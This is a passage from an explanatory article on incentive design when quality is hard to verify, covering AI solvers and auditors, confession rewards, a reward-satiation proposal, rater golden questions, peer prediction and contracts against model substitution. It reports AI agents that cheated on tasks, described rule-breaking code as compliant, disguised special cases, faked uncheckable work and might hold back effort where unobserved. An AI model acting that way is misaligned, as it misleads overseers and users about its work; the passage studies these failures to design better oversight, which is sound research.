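A moderate loss for failing makes careful work worth the effort, even with the same evaluator, because it doubles the difference between a pass and a fail while the effort stays the same. A large loss makes giving up the best choice, even on tasks that careful work would solve 80% of the time. This would remain true with the strong evaluator, because careful work would score −0.06 in the bottom row. Even with the moderate loss, a hasty bluff scores far above an honest admission.

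The training experiment by Agarwal and colleagues showed the same trade-off. It used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Python problems, one as the solver and the other as the auditor. The solver wrote a program or abstained. The auditor then read the program and either wrote one test meant to break it or let it pass. Full test suites determined whether the program was correct.

The researchers rated each outcome by how much a developer would value it:

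| Outcome | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Correct program, no objection | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, auditor catches it | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, auditor objects | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, nobody notices | −1.0 |

These values were used to choose the training rewards, not as the rewards themselves. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards, trained both models for a while, measured the resulting value on separate problems, and favoured the sets that had done well. It repeated this 80 times.

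On held-out problems, wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all outputs. The share stayed around 60% with fixed rewards or with a solver trained alone. When the solver attempted a problem, it was also right more often than before.

Much of the fall in wrong outputs came from abstaining. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, 56.75% of the new policy's outputs were wrong programs, compared with 84% for a policy trained on a fixed right-or-wrong reward. But the new policy also solved fewer problems, and its results were worse than the untrained model's on the researchers' own scale of values. In another run, they trained a solver alone and rewarded it for abstaining, and it abstained on almost everything.

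Each method had only one training run, and the experiment did not measure effort. Still, the collapse suggests that rewarding honesty and work with a single number is risky. Reporting "I could not do this" takes no work, and an evaluator that cannot tell whether the model could have done the task will give the same reward whether the report is honest or the model simply did not try.

### Confessions with a separate reward

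OpenAI's work on confessions, from late 2025, uses separate rewards for a model's answer and for its honesty about that answer. The model first answers and receives the usual reward. It then writes a confession, an account of where the answer fell short, and the reward for the confession depends only on whether it is honest. Admitting a shortfall does not lower the reward for the answer.

To see why the separation is important, suppose an honesty evaluator gives 1 point to each confession it accepts as honest and has index J for telling honest confessions from false ones. If an admission also lowers the answer's score by m points, honesty earns a higher expected total only when J is greater than m. When m is 0, any J above 0 is enough, so honesty scores higher even with a mediocre evaluator. A confessed omission is also quick to check, like a flaw that a critic points out.

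There is some evidence that agents often know enough to confess. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, agents that cheated almost always recognised in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules, and a third considered whether they would be caught. Yet 22% of reports described rule-breaking code as compliant, and 33% of solutions disguised a special case as a general rule. Greenblatt's agents also admitted gaps as soon as he asked. However, a confession cannot reveal an error that the model has not noticed.

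Rewarding honest reporting does not get the missing work done. An agent that opens 11 of 80 files and admits this receives the full honesty reward, but the weak evaluator still scores its answer as before. If hasty work scored higher than careful work, it still does. The user is better off, however, because they now know that 69 files remain.

A developer could use that information to send the agent back to finish, or to audit answers whose confessions look suspiciously clean. Deducting points from answers that come with an admission would reward finishing the job, but it would also make m greater than 0 and again give the agent a reason to hide unfinished work.

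### Guaranteeing the good score

Training on scores may produce a model that acts as though a high score were its goal, and such a model can get one by faking work that nobody can check. A 2026 proposal known as satiation would give the model a nearly perfect score on every task unless developers catch it undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. If the model has little to gain from faking, its other tendencies, including any tendency to be helpful, should have more influence on what it does.

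The guarantee would apply while the model is in use. Developers could even compute a training update using the promised reward and never apply that update to the deployed model. To find out how large the guarantee must be, they would have the model choose between a certain reward and a gamble on something better, and raise the certain reward until the model stopped choosing the gamble.

Its author compares the situation to training a hungry dog. Hunger makes the dog obedient while the trainer controls the food and can see the dog, but much less reliable when the dog is out of sight near a spilled bag of food.

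The author also sets out several ways the idea could fail:

- The model may try less hard. The prospect of reward may be what keeps it working after its code has failed the tests for the tenth time.
- More training might restore the effort, but the model might then no longer settle for the guaranteed score.
- If a model mostly seeks reward but also has some ambition for long-term power, satisfying the wish for reward could leave the ambition in charge.
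- The model may not believe the promise, or may not reveal what would satisfy it. In two informal trials, Claude Opus 4.6 largely denied having preferences of its own.

A guaranteed score resembles Holmstrom's flat wage and could make the model lazy, so the proposal depends on the model having some other reason to do the work well. The proposal also assumes that low effort is a means to a score. Greenblatt suspects it is a habit left over from training, which could persist after the score stops mattering. The author accepts that some reward hacking is probably ingrained in this way.

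The proposal includes no measurements of work quality. Its author suggests testing for lost effort on tasks that are easy to check, reasoning that a general loss of effort should appear there too. But a model that held back only where it expected nobody to notice would pass that test.

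## Paying raters and model providers when quality is hard to see

Raters and model providers can also do careless work that is hard to detect. A rater can save time by guessing, and a company that runs a model for customers can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. In both cases the buyer sees only the result, so the effort is hidden. Raters and providers know the terms of payment and can plan around them, so contract theory fits them more closely than it fits a policy in training.

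### Golden questions

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) starts from the assumption that raters drift towards random, effort-saving labels when nobody monitors them. Developers can monitor raters with golden questions, which are items with known answers mixed in among the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a simple contract based on them:

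1. The company includes n golden questions in the rater's work.
2. It uses the answers to estimate θ, the rater's level of commitment.
3. It pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the estimate passes a set mark.

In one version of their model, the rater attends to a share θ of the items and picks at random on the rest, and so gets a golden question right with probability θ + (1 − θ)/2. The rater dislikes risk and chooses θ by weighing the value of the pay against the effort. Each further rise in θ takes at least as much effort as the last.

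Liu and colleagues prove that some contract of this kind leads the rater to choose the θ that the company would choose if it could see effort directly. However, luck continues to affect who gets the bonus. The variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

and in some cases no contract does better. Going from 10 golden questions to 100 therefore reduces the variance by a factor of about 4.5. If θ were fixed, it would fall exponentially. The difference arises because a longer test makes a careful rater almost certain to pass, which gives that rater room to ease off. Raters end up close to the pass mark, where luck matters most.

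The researchers also tried golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person chose the safer of two responses to nine prompts, two of which were golden questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base payment for getting both right. Half of the people saw golden questions that looked like the others, while the rest saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response. The table shows accuracy on the other seven questions.

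| Type of golden question | Raters who got both right | Raters who missed at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Included an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The realistic questions separated careful raters from careless ones somewhat better, although a gap of 11 points is less than one question in seven. The instruction named a response at random, which could be the more harmful one. A rater who carefully chose the safer response but overlooked the instruction would then have failed.

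The experiment shows that golden questions can identify better raters, but it doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it. Two questions are a weak test, since a person guessing at random would get both right a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few dozen and a hundred.

The researchers want golden questions to have certain answers and to resemble the rest of the work. These aims conflict when work is hard to check, because few items have certain answers. A rater might skim, get the obvious comparisons right and guess on the close ones. The researchers used a reward model to find the questions with certain answers. If that model scores long responses higher, raters who favour long responses will pass.

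### Paying raters for predicting each other

Peer prediction pays a rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's report on the same item, so it doesn't require known answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces the idea to papers from 2004 and 2005.

Suppose two raters judge the same outputs, half of which are good. A careful rater is right 80% of the time, and the two raters' errors are independent. Two careful raters agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of outputs, while a rater who guesses agrees with the other 50% of the time. Paying for agreement would therefore reward care over guessing, but it would reward passing everything even more, because two raters who do that always agree.

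To fix this, the developer can subtract the rate at which the raters' reports match on *different* outputs. Raters who pass everything match just as often on different outputs, so they earn nothing.

| What the two raters do | Match on the same output | Match on different outputs | Average payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both judge carefully | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One judges carefully, one guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
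| Both pass everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both pass the longer half of the outputs | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row shows the payment rule's main weakness. Length is easier to judge than quality, and two raters who both judge by length earn nearly three times as much as two who rate carefully. They can do this without communicating if each expects the other to use length. Careful rating can also be stable, because if length is unrelated to quality, a rater who switches to length while the other rates carefully earns nothing. The payment rule does not determine which habit raters settle into.

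Peer prediction schemes usually guarantee only that honesty gives the highest *average* score, which is not enough if raters dislike risk or get a bonus for passing a threshold. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard, under which honest raters are at least as likely to reach any given score as they would be with any other strategy. They find that no existing scheme naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and prove that a new one does when there are two possible judgements.

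*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to AI models instead of human raters. An answer scores well if reading it helps a third, possibly weak model predict another model's answer. The method could also reward mistakes that models share, and Kohli's results suggest that they share many.

### Raters who use AI models

A rater can also avoid the work by asking an AI model for the labels. In the example above, suppose the model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the other rater's. A rater who copies its labels earns 0.18, the same as a careful rater. If both raters copy the same model and it passes half of the outputs, each earns 0.50.

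*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to this problem. The developer collects labels from AI models and pays raters only for agreement with each other beyond what those labels explain.

A simplified version splits the outputs into those the model passed and those it failed, then compares raters' reports within each group. A copier gives every output in a group the same label and so earns nothing. Two careful raters match on 68% of shared outputs and about 56% of different ones, so they still earn about 0.12. However, the developer must have labels similar to those the raters are copying, and a shared habit such as favouring longer outputs would need its own correction.

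Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for their method under a model of how raters collude, and show on real crowdsourcing data that it can detect low-effort cheating. They do not establish how many raters use AI models to do their work.

Even raters who make the final decision themselves can be strongly influenced by a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared people who labelled texts on subjective questions with and without such suggestions. The researchers treated the majority label as the right answer and graded the models against it using F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For a Llama model, the scores were 0.44 and 0.79.

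These raters saw the suggestions openly, so the experiment does not measure cheating. But it shows that AI-assisted labels can make a model judge look much more accurate than it is, which matters if a developer uses human labels to decide whether to trust that judge.

### Providers that serve a cheaper model

Customers usually pay for a named model by the token and receive only text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could profit by secretly using a smaller model or a compressed version of the advertised one. The provider could also mix real and substitute outputs, or recognise test questions and use the advertised model only for those.

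No single response reveals the substitution, so an audit has to compare many. This is harder because honest providers use different settings, which also change the text. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that estimates what share of responses comes from a substitute. When every response came from a substitute, the estimate was 53%. When the provider had only slightly changed a setting that controls randomness, it was 4%. The audit could therefore distinguish cheating from an ordinary adjustment, but it underestimated the cheating by almost half.

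*API-TAIL* (2026) tested another audit on 26 honest services and six known substitute models, using 143,955 responses in total. These experiments measure how well audits work, not how often providers cheat.

### Paying by measured quality

A provider paid by the token has no reason to use the better model if customers can't tell the difference. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) propose paying according to an automatic evaluator's score instead.

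The provider can use any of n models, and model i costs cᵢ to run. The evaluator gives its output score j with probability Fᵢⱼ, and the buyer pays tⱼ for that score. To get the best model, n, at the lowest average price, the buyer solves

$$\min_{t \ge 0} \sum_j F_{nj} t_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j F_{nj} t_j - c_n \ \ge \ \sum_j F_{ij} t_j - c_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

The condition requires the best model to be at least as profitable for the provider as any other. A buyer with a limited budget can minimise the largest possible payment instead.

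The buyer may not know the provider's costs, but may know that the best model costs at most b more than the cheapest. Saig and colleagues prove that the smallest budget that works for all such costs is b/(1 − R), where R is the sum of the false positive and false negative rates of the best available test for telling the best model's outputs from the others'. Since 1 − R is Youden's index, the budget is

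$$\frac{b}{J}$$

If the best model costs 1 cent more per response, a test with a J of 0.5 requires payments of up to 2 cents, and a test with a J of 0.1 requires up to 10 cents. If J is 0, no payment works. Here, J measures how well the test separates *models*. If two models are almost equally good, J can be low even when the evaluator judges each output perfectly.

Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for three sizes of Llama 2, an open model, using GPT-4's scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations. They estimated that running the largest model takes $0.64 of electricity per million tokens. If payments can never fall as the score rises, the cheapest contract costs the buyer $4.19 on average. That is over six times the electricity cost, because the models' scores overlap. The contract costs $4.82 if the buyer knows only the range of the provider's costs.

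If payments are allowed to fall as scores rise, the average payment drops to $0.86, but one score then earns $73.40. At most about 1.2% of responses can earn that amount, and 80 conversations are too few to estimate such a low frequency reliably.

On programming problems graded by tests, the easier set required higher payments because the largest model led the others by less. Newer models can be even closer in performance. In data from *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, GPT-5 solved 65.0% of software repairs and GPT-5 mini solved 59.8%, but GPT-5 cost about eight times as much to run. A buyer who paid separately for each successful repair would have to spend about eleven times GPT-5's running cost to make it the more profitable model for the provider to use. Judging repairs in batches would lower that figure, but many buyers would do better to accept the smaller model.

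Saig and colleagues calculated all of these payments from benchmark data and did not test them with providers. They also assumed that the provider only chooses which model to run. A real provider could adjust a cheap model's outputs to get higher scores from the judge, and the judges described earlier gave high scores to some very poor responses.

### Buying a better evaluation only when it helps

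Accurate evaluation can cost more than the work itself. *Adaptive Contracts* considers a buyer who first gets a cheap signal, k, such as the length of a response, and then decides whether to pay dₖ for a closer inspection. Let pₖ be 1 if the buyer inspects after signal k and 0 if not. The buyer pays sₖ without an inspection and tₖⱼ after an inspection with result j. If the provider uses model i, the average payment is

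$$T_i = \sum_k q^0_{ik} \Big[ (1-p_k)\, s_k + p_k \sum_j q^k_{ij}\, t_{kj} \Big]$$

where the q's are the probabilities of each signal and each inspection result. To obtain model i, the buyer minimises Tᵢ plus the average cost of inspections, subject to Tᵢ − cᵢ being at least as large as for any other model. The buyer solves this for each model and picks the one that leaves the most value after all costs.

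The paper proves that computers can solve the problem efficiently when there are only a few models, but that in general even finding a roughly optimal contract can be intractable. The cost of inspection can also cancel out the gain from using a better model. If the better model produces 2 units of value and costs 1 to run, but proving that the provider used it costs another 1, the buyer gains nothing.

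The paper's main example uses answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o to 805 prompts. The cheap signal is whether an answer has at least 250 characters. In an inspection, which costs $0.30, a person compares the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that wins the comparison is worth $2 to the buyer.

Under the best contract, a long answer earns $0.03 without inspection. Every short answer is inspected and earns $0.47 if it wins. The table applies these rounded payments to the paper's probabilities.

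| Model | Short answers | Short answers that win | Average payment | Running cost | Provider's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21% | 22% | 4.54¢ | 0.03¢ | 4.51¢ |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 39% | 4.53¢ | 0.03¢ | 4.50¢ |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 46% | 5.05¢ | 0.47¢ | 4.58¢ |

GPT-4o is the most profitable choice, and the buyer inspects only 11% of its answers. After all payments, the buyer keeps about $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that always or never inspects. Paying based on length alone could not get the provider to use GPT-4o, because GPT-4o mini writes long answers slightly more often and costs less.

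However, the provider earns less than a tenth of a cent more by choosing GPT-4o. About 89 of GPT-4o's 805 answers were short, and 41 of those won. If only 39 had won, the same payments would have made the cheaper models more profitable. The paper tests how random variation in the prompts affects the result, but it calculates a new contract for each sample, so the test does not show whether one fixed contract would keep working. A buyer could pay more to leave a safety margin.

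The contract also gives the provider a reason to shorten answers. A short answer from GPT-4o mini earns 18 cents on average, and a long one earns 3 cents. If the provider told that model to be brief and its short answers kept winning 39% of the time, the provider would earn about four times as much as it would with GPT-4o. The buyer would have to inspect every answer. The paper's theoretical model excludes this strategy because the provider can choose only among language models with fixed behavior.

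Its other case, on software repairs, uses a few tests as the cheap signal and more tests as the inspection. When the extra tests are cheap, the best contract requires them after the first ones all pass. When they cost more, it requires them only after the first ones all fail, and when they cost more still, it never requires them. These results also come from benchmark data, with no real provider involved.

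### A simulated market with fraudulent sellers

Reputation could reduce the need for special contracts if buyers can learn from earlier purchases. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market, the setting of Akerlof's model, with AI models as the 12 sellers and 12 buyers. One dishonest operator controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase, and when the reputation of one of the operator's sellers fell too low, the operator replaced it with a new identity.

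Fraud accounted for less than 5% of revenue with three fraudulent sellers and 10% to 17% with nine. With nine, bids also fell from about ten per round to six. The researchers ran each setting three times.

The experiment is informative about deliberate fraud by sellers who can easily take new names, but less so about ordinary low quality, where a seller may describe mediocre work honestly or not know that it is poor. The fraudulent sellers also could not improve their cars, so the simulation does not test whether better incentives would raise quality. Most importantly, buyers learned a car's true quality as soon as they bought it. Someone who buys a long report or a large piece of software may not discover its faults for months, and would leave a good review in the meantime.
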